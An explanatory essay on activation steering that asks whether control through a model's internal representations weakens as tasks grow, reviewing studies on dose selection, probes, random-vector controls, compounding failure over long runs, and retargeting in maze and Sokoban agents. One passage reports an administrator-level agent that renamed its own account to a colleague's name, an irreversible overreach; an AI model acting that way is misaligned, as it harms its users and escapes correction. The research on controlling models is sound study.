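# Does control through internal representations weaken as tasks grow?

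## What it means to control a model through its internal representations

Activation steering changes a neural network's behavior by altering its activations, the intermediate values it computes while it runs. The method grew out of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and researchers have used it to change a language model's tone, topic, truthfulness and readiness to refuse requests. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with two more familiar ways of adapting a trained model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which are learned parameters that stay the same from one run to the next, and prompting changes the input text. Steering changes the activations without changing the weights or the prompt.

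Most demonstrations use short tasks, typically one reply to one prompt. It is much less clear whether the same control holds for bigger tasks, and the answer depends on what "control" and "bigger" mean.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software uses these scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

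*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream, a running total that each layer takes as input and adds its own output to. Whatever a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Steering, in which an experimenter adds a vector to the stream, can work because later layers process that vector just as they process an earlier layer's output. The paper also reports hints that some components remove what others have added, which is a first reason for caution about steering.

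The stream has hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Steering rests on the assumption that a property such as sentiment corresponds to a direction in this space, so that moving the state along that direction strengthens the property. Ostermann and colleagues need the assumption to hold only approximately. They also warn that directions for different properties overlap, so steering one property can change another.

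### Making and applying a steering vector

To find a direction, researchers compare examples that differ in the property they care about. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, needed only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They ran the model on each, recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted one set from the other. Then they multiplied the difference by a chosen strength, added it to the stream while the model processed a new prompt, and let the remaining layers run as usual. With the love vector added, the model completed "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult. When they added a wedding vector at the most effective layer, over 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

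A single pair carries a lot of accident with it. The method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) therefore uses a whole dataset of pairs, and averaging over pairs has become a standard recipe. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives it as

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are the activations for the two halves of pair $i$, $v$ is the steering vector, and $h$ and $h'$ are the states of the residual stream before and after the intervention. The dose is $\alpha$, and a negative dose pushes the state in the opposite direction.

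Suppose a residual stream held just two numbers, the first for tone and the second for format. Two cheerful examples give activations of (3, 2) and (4, 1), and their gloomy counterparts give (1, 0) and (2, 1). The differences are (2, 2) and (2, 0), so the steering vector is their average, (2, 1). Adding it shifts tone by 2, as intended, but also shifts format by 1, because the first cheerful example happened to differ from its gloomy counterpart in format as well.

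Suppose a new state is (−3, 1), and the reply is cheerful when tone is above 0 and well formed when format is below 4. A dose of 1 gives (−1, 2), and the reply is still gloomy. A dose of 2 gives (1, 3), and the reply is cheerful and well formed. A dose of 4 gives (5, 5), and the reply is cheerful but garbled. Only doses between 1.5 and 3 make the reply both cheerful and well formed. Real networks are far less tidy, but researchers do have to search for a workable dose and layer, and they find that too much of a vector wrecks the output.

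### Other ways to intervene

An experimenter can also remove a direction by subtracting however much of it the current state contains. If $d$ is the direction scaled to length 1, then $h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$. In the example, this turns (−3, 1) into (−1, 2), as a dose of 1 would, and turns (1, 3) into (−1, 2), as a dose of −1 would. Removal is therefore steering with a dose that depends on the state. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) used a version that measures from the average state instead of from zero. Removing the language direction at the last layer of a small model, Qwen 3.5-2B, cut the share of Chinese characters in its Chinese output from 0.890 to 0.176. The same removal in early and middle layers had almost no effect.

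Setting an activation by hand is a cruder method. The experimenter overwrites the tone number with, say, 3 and gets (3, 1). This leaves format unchanged, but it works only when one or a few activations represent the property, as they do for the target in the network studied in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023).

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting activations in one run with those saved from another. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, one placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris and one placing the Colosseum in Rome. The experimenter runs both, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to Paris, that activation was enough to produce the difference between the two answers. Patching is mainly a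 diagnostic, and it transfers everything the copied activation contains, wanted or not.

Weight editing makes a targeted, permanent change to a model's parameters, so nobody has to intervene at run time afterward. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, altered one matrix in one layer so that the model placed Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) notes that a steering vector is easy to remove but acts all the time, relevant or not, whereas editing one neuron's output weights amounts to adding a steering vector that acts only when that neuron fires. The difference hardly matters over one reply, but over a thousand steps an always-on vector has many more chances to act where it isn't wanted.

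### Reading a property and controlling it

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. In the two-number example, a probe for tone would check whether the tone number is above 0.

A good probe score is weaker evidence than it looks. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can do well by memorising which words go with which label, which is why researchers also train probes on random labels as a check. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, sets three tests of increasing difficulty. A probe should work on fresh data of the same kind. It should still work, without retraining, when someone changes the input that the property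 depends on, for instance by swapping the instruction for a different one. And pushing the activations along the probe's direction should change what the robot does. Passing the easier tests does not guarantee passing the last one. (Pushing the needle of a fuel gauge does not fill the tank.)

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, found a wide gap between detecting hazards from a model's activations and correcting its answers by steering. They gave 400 patient cases, 144 of them hazardous, to Qwen 2.5 7B, which flagged 65 of the hazardous ones. A probe on its activations did far better, ranking a hazardous case above a harmless one about 98% of the time. Yet the best steering method they tried corrected only 19 of the 79 missed hazards, and it made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had flagged.

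Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness by splitting its input activations into thousands of simpler features. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's answer flipped up to 27% of true-or-false answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Much of what the probe picked up was correlated with the model's answers without driving them.

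Entanglement is another possible reason. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after a long chain of reasoning. Liu tested 29 steering configurations, and none helped. Pushing along the direction that these failures shared with other errors lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points, and Liu concludes that the direction overlaps with the computation that produces right answers. However, the probe used to read the model's internal representations was weak. It was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class.

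Steering can also work where reading fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested six models on 12 simple tasks, such as giving an antonym or a past tense. It read the models with the logit lens, which applies a model's own final step to an intermediate state to see which tokens rank highest. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the lens could not find the answer at any layer. Only 3 combinations were readable but not steerable. This contrasts with the medical results, although Liu and Nadaf both tested Llama-3.1-8B. The contrast is only a hint that complexity makes the difference, because the two studies define both reading and success differently.

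Finding where a model stores a fact also does not establish where to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used patching to find where a model stored 652 facts, then edited its weights at various layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the patching results raised that to 94.8%.

### Three ways a task can grow

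Consider an agent, a language model acting in repeated steps, whose job is to rename one invoice in a folder of ten files.

The environment grows if the folder holds ten thousand files and the job is still to rename one. The agent then has more places to look and more situations it could end up in.

The horizon is the number of steps or turns over which the model must act, so it grows if an agent must rename three hundred invoices one after another. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) measures it by the fewest actions that would complete the task, because an agent that fails repeatedly can take 50 actions on a simple job. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also separates required from realised length, since failures can turn twenty operations into eighty. The distinction matters for steering because a vector that causes an agent to make more mistakes will lengthen its runs. If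 runs are then sorted by observed length, steering will appear to do worst on long tasks, even if the tasks required few actions.

A task becomes more complex when it involves more subgoals, tools, constraints or inferences. For example, an agent may still have only one invoice to rename, but must first check the amount against a ledger using a second tool and convert the currency, and must leave the invoice alone if it is disputed. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* measures part of this complexity as the largest number of nested subgoals or branching decisions on any path through the task.

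The three are distinct, but they tend to occur together. For example, a folder of ten thousand files usually takes more steps to search than a smaller one.

Switching to a larger or more capable model is a different kind of change, because it replaces the thing being controlled. The residual stream of Qwen 3.5-2B has 2,048 numbers and that of Qwen 3.5-9B has 4,096, so a vector from one does not fit the other. Srivastav could steer all seven models tested, from about 1 to 27 billion parameters, but the best layers for steering differed between models. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) distinguishes three terms that are easy to confuse: a long horizon is a property of the task, a long context (the amount of text a model can process at once) is a property of the model, and "time horizon" usually means how long a task an agent can complete, measured in human working time. The same model completes longer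 tasks with a better agent scaffold, which is the instructions, tools and loop around the model.

### Two ways to lose control

The claim that control weakens as tasks grow can mean that the intended effect shrinks, as when a steered agent starts out cheerful but is gloomy by step 50. It can also mean that the effect persists while the task fails. Srivastav tried to make Qwen 3.5-2B reason in Chinese on 200 easy science questions. The test clearly shows the second kind of failure, although it increased the steering strength rather than the size of the task.

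| Condition | Reasoning in Chinese | Valid final answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| Prompt asking for Chinese | 70.5% | 99% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98% | 87% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Strong steering scores perfectly on language but leaves the model unable to answer any of the questions. Even with moderate steering, most of the loss in accuracy came from malformed answers, since 92.5% of the valid answers were correct.

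These failures need opposite fixes, as the two-number example shows. If a harder task produces a gloomier starting state of (−5, 1), a dose of 2 gives (−1, 3). The tone is no longer cheerful, and raising the dose to 2.7 restores it. If the starting state is still (−3, 1) but the task requires a format number below 2.8 instead of 4, the same dose of 2 gives (1, 3). The output is cheerful but malformed, and the dose has to come down to about 1.7. No dose works from a starting state of (−9, 1), because any dose large enough to fix the tone ruins the format.

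## Designing a test that can show control being lost

Suppose an experimenter steers the invoice agent to ask the user before renaming a file. It asks every time in a folder of ten files, but less often on a bigger job. The steering may have stopped working, but a useful test has to distinguish that from other explanations: the steering strength may no longer suit the task, the model may be failing at the bigger job with or without steering, the vector may just be disrupting the model, or the job may contain more steps at which something can go wrong.

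### Choosing the dose and enlarging the task

The experimenter first defines the target behaviour and keeps that definition at every task size. They then need to test a range of doses on the large task as well as the small one. Otherwise, a failure on the large task could just mean that the dose chosen on the small task was wrong for the large one.

In a sweep of many doses, the best one may score well by luck. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, dealt with this by choosing settings on one set of questions and testing them unchanged on another. The study covered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, such as refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each behaviour, Raj picked a layer, tried nine doses from −2 to 2, and kept the most effective dose whose loss of accuracy on three standard benchmarks stayed within a fixed limit.

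The effect on behaviour held up almost perfectly. Steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.125 on average during selection and by 0.124 on fresh questions. Accuracy was more fragile. With a budget of one percentage point, 32 of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction had no usable dose, and only 9 of the other 24 passed on both behaviour and accuracy when retested. With three points, 40 of 55 passed. (Part of the trouble at one point is statistical, since a small sample can fail so strict a limit without any real damage.)

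The large task should differ from the small one in only one respect, which is hard to arrange. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave unsteered models the same problem at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the opening steps, which both versions share. Doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on those shared steps in all four experiments. But the longer version also put longer lists in the prompt, and these accounted for the largest single part of the drop on both models. Much of the apparent effect of a longer horizon therefore came from a larger environment.

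### Keeping three scores apart

The experimenter should record the target effect, the task success rate and the off-target effects separately, because a combined score would not distinguish between different kinds of failure. Srivastav's strong steering produced a perfect target score with a task success rate of zero. An agent that asks and renames correctly, but also starts asking permission to open each folder, has an off-target problem.

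*AgentHabit* (2026) has a good design to follow, although it steers with prompts instead of vectors. It gave two models one behavioural instruction at a time on 86 everyday tasks, then measured the change in the targeted behaviour separately from changes in 22 others. Three unsteered runs per task served as the reference.

No list of off-target effects is complete. Raj's settings for the three-point budget were chosen to protect three benchmarks, yet accuracy on a fourth, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. Only 14 of the 56 individual drops were statistically clear. The damage also depends on what the vector is for. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method largely preserved a model's abilities when steering it toward compassion, but lowered its score on a general knowledge exam by 16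 points when steering it toward honesty. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) takes the most systematic approach, steering each of 67 behaviours in turn and measuring the effect on all the others.

### Prompts and random vectors as controls

Comparing steering with a plain instruction in the prompt shows whether a loss of control is specific to steering. If a written instruction to ask first loses its effect at the same rate as steering does, then something about the larger task makes the agent less obedient in general. Prompting is also the practical alternative to steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two models and found that no activation steering method had a stronger effect than the best prompt without also causing more side effects overall.

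Random vectors of equal size show whether any push of that strength would have had the same effect. A random vector can itself change the behaviour being measured. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random vector moved it by 6.6 percentage points at one dose and 7.8 at double that dose. The real vector had a much larger effect, but an experimenter with a weaker vector and no random control could have mistaken a shift of that size for success. One random vector is also too few. Raj drew 20 for each setting and found average effects close to zero.

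Matching vectors by length is also imprecise, because two vectors of the same length can disrupt a model to very different degrees. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) instead adjusted the strength of each vector until all of them changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated text by the same amount. They measured this change with KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. None of the 320 random vectors they tested had as large an effect as a vector for steering against sycophancy.

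A tougher control keeps the original example pairs but flips the sign of each pair's difference at random before averaging. Of 320 vectors made this way, 4 beat the real one. Luo and colleagues found out why by measuring each vector's cosine with the real one, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A quarter of the vectors had a cosine above 0.5, and all four that beat the real one were above 0.8. The sign flips had often failed to remove the original direction, so anyone who uses this control should report the cosines too.

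All of these controls are needed in the large task as well as the small one, because a random push that does no harm over one reply might make a run of a hundred steps fail.

### The unsteered model at every size

Suppose a steered agent completes 80% of small tasks and 40% of large ones. If the unsteered agent falls from 90% to 45%, steering loses one success in nine at both sizes, so it is no more harmful on large tasks. If the unsteered agent falls only from 90% to 88%, steering causes nearly all of the steered agent's decline. The steered agent's results are the same in both cases, so the test must also measure the unsteered agent at each size. The target behaviour, such as asking for confirmation, needs the same comparison, because an unsteered agent might also do it less often as a task gets longer.

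Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, report figures that show how easily one could go wrong. They steered models on tool use, first in single requests and then in conversations where later actions depend on earlier ones. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with the steering method that did best in the longer conversations:

| Condition | Right decision, single request | Success, multi-turn conversation |
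|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 32.0% | 8.3% |
| Prompt | 40.5% | 9.5% |
| Steered | 40.3% | 10.5% |

The steered model's score in the bottom row falls sharply on the larger task, but the unsteered model's score falls by about the same proportion and remains slightly lower, so the drop alone isn't evidence that control collapsed. The size of the drop also has no clear meaning, because the two columns use different scoring rules. Success rates on the larger task are so low that the test could hardly detect further damage from steering, so the larger task has to be one that the unsteered model can usually do.

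### The arithmetic of long runs

The chance that an agent obeys throughout a task falls as the task gets longer, even if control at each step stays equally good. If the agent obeys at each step with probability $p < 1$, and the steps are independent, it obeys at all $n$ steps with probability $p^n$.

| Obeys at each step | All 10 steps | All 100 steps | All 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
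| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the number of steps at which an agent's chance of a perfect run drops to $s$. If the agent obeys at each step with probability $p$, that number is about $\ln s / \ln p$, so an agent that obeys 99% of the time has a 50% chance of a perfect run over 69 steps.

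The table also shows that a short test can miss failures that matter in a long task. A vector that works 99% of the time has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 100 separate prompts, but it would almost never get through 1,000 steps without a lapse.

Real steps are not independent, and the dependence can push the result either way. If an agent always obeys on half of its tasks and obeys at 98% of steps on the other half, the average is still 99%. But 57% of 100-step runs are then perfect, compared with 37% if steps were independent, and 50% of 1,000-step runs are perfect, compared with almost none. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark of unsteered assistants, provides a real example. No model fulfilled more than 69.6% of requests, so if successes were independent, no model would have fulfilled all three requests in more than about 34% of dialogues. The best model did so in 39.8%, so failures must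 have clustered in certain dialogues.

Trends across tasks of different lengths can be misleading when the tasks also differ in difficulty. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent's risk of failure stays constant through a task, and in 2026 concluded that it declines. Zhao shows that the usual curve of success against task length cannot establish a decline, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. Running the same task several times and scoring every run at a fixed early checkpoint both help avoid this problem.

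Dependence between steps lowers reliability when one failure makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then named one word per turn and had the model keep a running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken about 69 turns. The more errors the researchers planted in the conversation history, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone also reduced accuracy. Models that reason before answering did not become more error-prone after seeing their own mistakes, and the best of them, GPT-5, could execute over 2,100 steps in a single turn.

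For steering, the lesson is to score obedience at every step. A steered agent that skips one confirmation might go on skipping them because the lapse is now in its context, and a single score for the whole run would not reveal this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the general formula,

$$S_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - \lambda_t),$$

where $S_n$ is the chance of getting through $n$ steps without failure and $\lambda_t$ is the risk of a first failure at step $t$. A constant risk of $1-p$ gives back $p^n$. If control really does weaken during a run, the risk at a given step should rise by more in steered runs than in unsteered ones.

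### Recovery, and what counts as obeying

An agent can also correct a mistake before it matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or unsalvageable. Suppose a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of becoming unsalvageable. Without recovery, about 11% of runs are still salvageable after 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, five in six errors are fixed in time, lasting failures occur at about 0.5% of steps, and roughly 60% of runs are still salvageable after 100 steps.

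A steered agent may recover from disobedience less often than from explicit errors, because disobedience usually produces no error message. If the invoice agent renames a file without asking, for example, the rename succeeds. *ASIWorld* (2026), which placed agents in a simulated survival world, found that most of them eventually got past explicit errors, although one ran into 468 rejections before it succeeded at 7 building commands. The agents did worse when no error message prompted them to act.

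For some goals, recovery comes too late. An agent asked to produce a correctly named set of invoices can make a mistake, notice it and correct it. But if the goal is never to rename a file without permission, a single lapse is a failure, so the test should measure the probability that the agent obeys at every step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent that needed information from a colleague named Alex Turner. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to the wrong person and then waited for 81 turns. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have restored the account. For other goals, such as keeping a cheerful tone, an average is good enough, because ten gloomy messages in a thousand hardly matter. Since the same run can pass by one standard and fail by another, the experimenter has to decide which kind of goal is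 at stake before the test.

### Taking path length out of the score

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* uses a score that corrects for compounding. The network assigns a probability to each possible move, and in these mazes there is exactly one shortest path to any square. The normalised path probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along that path,

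$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the correct move at step $i$.

If every correct move has a probability of 0.9, the chance of following the whole path is 35% for 10 steps and 0.5% for 50 steps, but the normalised path probability is 0.9 for both. If the normalised probability is instead 0.9 for the short path and 0.8 for the long one, the correct moves on the long path must be less likely on average, because extra length alone would not lower it.

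Distant targets might be less likely even without any intervention, however, since they can lie in parts of the maze that the network seldom heads for. The paper therefore also divides the score by the unmodified network's score. A ratio above 1 means the intervention helps, and a ratio that falls with distance means it helps less on longer paths.

The normalised path probability can hide a single step at which control fails almost completely, because the easy steps around it raise the score. If one move on a path has a probability of 0.01 and all the others have 0.99, the normalised path probability is 0.63 for a 10-step path and 0.95 for a 100-step path, although the chance of completing the path drops from 0.9% to 0.4%. The lowest step probability is therefore worth reporting as well.

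An agent that works with language can usually complete a task by many routes, so there is no single path to score. A rough per-step equivalent is the $n$th root of the share of $n$-step runs in which the agent obeyed throughout. If the agent obeyed throughout in 37% of 100-step runs, the figure is 0.99 per step. Computing it separately for each task is safer, because pooling tasks of unequal difficulty can make the figure rise with length, as it would in the half-and-half mixture above.

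### Have recent evaluations caught up?

Critics of steering research have complained that most tests use multiple-choice questions, which poorly represent the free text a deployed model writes, and that papers tend to test a new method on datasets made for that method. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) illustrate the first problem in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. They steered a model to accept changes from its developers. Given a choice between authorizing and refusing a more formal tone, the model authorized the change. Asked the same question without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization.

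Researchers have largely stopped relying on multiple choice alone. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) took an early step by removing the answer options from existing questions and having GPT-4 rate the replies. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) calls free text scored by a language model "the standard setting" and uses multiple choice as an extra check. *Sweep Less, Steer More* still starts with multiple choice, which it describes as unrepresentative of deployment, before moving on to free text.

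Switching from multiple choice to free text matters a lot. When Raj tested the frozen settings on free text, steering still moved sycophancy in both directions, but steering toward hallucination and steering away from it both raised the hallucination score slightly. In 12 of 288 comparisons, at least one reply reached the 4,096-token limit unfinished, which cannot happen when the model only picks a letter. A new weakness of free text is that the scores depend on another model's judgement. Raj did not check the judge against human ratings, and when Luo and colleagues checked theirs, it failed.

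The second complaint is also much weaker now. *AxBench* (2025) compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the same tests across 500 concepts, though Yang and colleagues point out that it checked side effects only on fluency and instruction following. Their own suite uses 15 measures. Tests on agents have also begun to appear. For example, *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) used 50 tool-using scenarios of up to five turns, and Cai and colleagues used 600 multi-turn conversations.

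What is still missing is a test that combines these improvements with a controlled increase in task size. The three most thorough evaluations each leave something out:

| Evaluation | Unsteered model | Prompt | Random vectors | Larger tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cai and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but with different tasks and scoring |

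Zhao's paired design, which gives the same problem to the same model at two lengths, would fill the last column properly. Zhao used it only on unsteered models, but an experimenter could add a steering vector.

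## Making the environment larger: mazes, puzzles and grids

Mazes and board games are convenient for studying larger environments because an experimenter can add squares without changing the rules or the goal. An early study measured how internal control of a small maze-solving network varied with the size of the maze. Later researchers altered the plans of an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and tried to read and change a language model's internal map of a grid.

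### One edited activation in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* examines a network that moves a mouse through a maze toward a piece of cheese. Other researchers had trained it by reinforcement learning, adjusting its weights so that it received more reward for reaching the cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters and takes a small image of the whole maze as input. At each step it moves the mouse up, down, left or right, or keeps it in place. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes reaches it and sometimes heads for the top right instead.

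About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid laid over the picture of the maze, for 32,768 activations in all. In 11 of the channels, the researchers saw high values where the cheese was, and these moved when they moved the cheese. To check that these channels affect the mouse, they replaced their values with values from other mazes and looked at the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

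Retargeting means changing an agent's internal representation of its goal so that it pursues a different one. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at a chosen spot in the maze often made the mouse go to that part of the maze and ignore the real cheese.

The paper scores retargeting by normalised path probability, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route. In 13×13 mazes without real cheese, editing channel 55 averaged 0.647 over all open squares, and editing all 11 channels at a dose of 1.0 averaged 0.695. Putting real cheese on the target square, with no edit, worked better than either.

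For a target ten moves away, the mouse has about a 1.3% chance of walking straight there at a score of 0.647, and about 2.6% at a score of 0.695. Its real chance of getting there is higher, because it can also arrive after a pause or a wrong turn, which the score leaves out.

### Larger mazes and more remote targets

The researchers repeated the test on 100 mazes of various sizes, up to 25×25. The average score fell as the mazes grew. At a given size, editing all 11 channels worked best, editing the seven most effective came second, and editing channel 55 alone came last, although it used by far the highest dose per channel. The doses were the same for every maze size, so doses that were wrong for large mazes could account for some of the decline.

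In the blog post that announced the work, also called *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, the researchers remarked that one larger maze seemed to allow more retargeting, not less. They had not yet done the quantitative analysis, and that maze turned out to be unrepresentative.

The score also fell with distance from the mouse's habitual route, which runs from its starting point at the bottom left to the top-right corner. It averaged about 0.9 for targets on the route and less than 0.3 for targets 25 steps off it, and levelled off at around 0.2 for the most remote squares. A mouse that picked one of the five actions at random would score 0.2, so the edited network follows the direct route to those squares about as well as it would by chance.

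Even so, retargeting beat the unedited network at every distance. The ratio of the two scores was about 5 for some targets near the route, then declined, but it never fell to 1. The unedited network scores below random on the way to remote squares because it is heading somewhere else. For the most remote targets, then, the edit seems to do little more than cancel the attraction of the corner. (The figures for long distances are also noisier, because only the larger mazes contain such squares.)

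### Why remote targets are harder

A competing goal explains part of the decline. The edit makes the network act as though there were cheese at the chosen spot, but the network doesn't always go for real cheese either. The researchers tried to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese in about 5,000 mazes, using three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the straight line from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, while always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance increased. If it doesn't go for real cheese in a remote part of the maze, it probably won't go for imaginary cheese there either.

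A reader of the blog post asked whether channel 55 represents a motivation or a belief about where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that changing the believed location is part of what he means by retargeting the motivation. But the distinction matters in larger environments, because changing the believed location doesn't increase the network's interest in cheese at that location. One result suggests that this interest is hard to increase. The researchers made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Adding this vector did not make the mouse more attracted to the cheese.

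Weakening the competing goal also proved hard. They made another vector by comparing a maze with a version where the mouse could get further into the top-right corner. Adding it drew the mouse toward the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there.

Undiscovered circuits are a second cause. Real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must also get information about the cheese by other paths, which still carry the old information after an edit. But this cannot explain the whole decline, because real cheese also attracts the network less at greater distances. Plotting the score for real cheese at each distance would separate the two causes. The fall in that curve would measure the effect of the competing goal, and the gap between it and the curve for edited activations would measure the effect of the undiscovered circuits.

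The average score could also fall as mazes grow because a larger share of their squares are far from the mouse's habitual route. Suppose that in mazes of every size, the score is 0.9 on the route, 0.5 at a medium distance and 0.3 far away. A small maze with half its squares on the route and half at a medium distance averages 0.7. A large maze with 20% of its squares on the route, 40% at a medium distance and 40% far away averages 0.5, even though the mouse is just as easy to send to a square at any given distance. The published curve for maze size pools all distances, and the curve for distance pools all maze sizes, so they cannot show whether size has an effect of its own. That would require comparing squares at the same distance in small and large mazes.

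The distance curve has a similar problem. Suppose every path to a target starts with ten moves along the habitual route, each with a probability of 0.9, followed by a detour where each correct move has a probability of 0.2. The score is 0.42 for a detour of 10 moves, 0.31 for 25 and 0.26 for 50. These scores are close to the published curve, even though control stays constant throughout the detour. The data therefore fit a network that is hard to control anywhere off its habitual route at least as well as one whose control fades with every step.

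If so, the important feature of a large environment is how much of it lies away from the places the agent usually heads for. This would be fairly easy to test, because the group that trained the network made 15 versions, with the cheese confined to blocks from 1×1 to 15×15. The retargeting scores come from the 5×5 version. If the competing goal is the main problem, a version trained with cheese over a wider area should be easier to send to remote squares.

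The cheese vector shows another way size can matter. Subtracting it makes the mouse ignore the cheese most of the time. Adding random numbers of a similar size instead made the mouse's behavior incoherent, so the effect does not come from disruption alone. But a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. One vector is enough for a 3×3 maze, while a 25×25 maze needs about 25, each covering a 5×5 block. Even if each vector worked perfectly in its own block, an experimenter with only one would lose control over most of the larger maze.

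### Rewriting a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets. It cannot pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and the agent has to plan ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays on 8×8 boards with four boxes. Its network is recurrent, so it carries activations from one step to the next, and a plan can persist in them. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board.

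Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read two things from the numbers for a square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. In both cases, "never" was a possible answer. When the answers were drawn as arrows over the whole board, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

To change the agent's plan, they used the probes' directions as steering vectors. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the unedited agent always takes the short one. At every step they added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route, and they added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had set off along it. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

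On 200 levels that tested the agent's own path, the edits succeeded 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer. On 200 levels that tested a box's path, they succeeded 56% to 81% of the time. Vectors of similar size from untrained probes succeeded on average 28% to 34% of the time for the agent's path and 4% to 32% for a box's, though results varied widely from probe to probe. The trained vectors clearly did more than disrupt the agent, although for boxes in the first layer they succeeded only 56% of the time, compared with 32% for the untrained ones.

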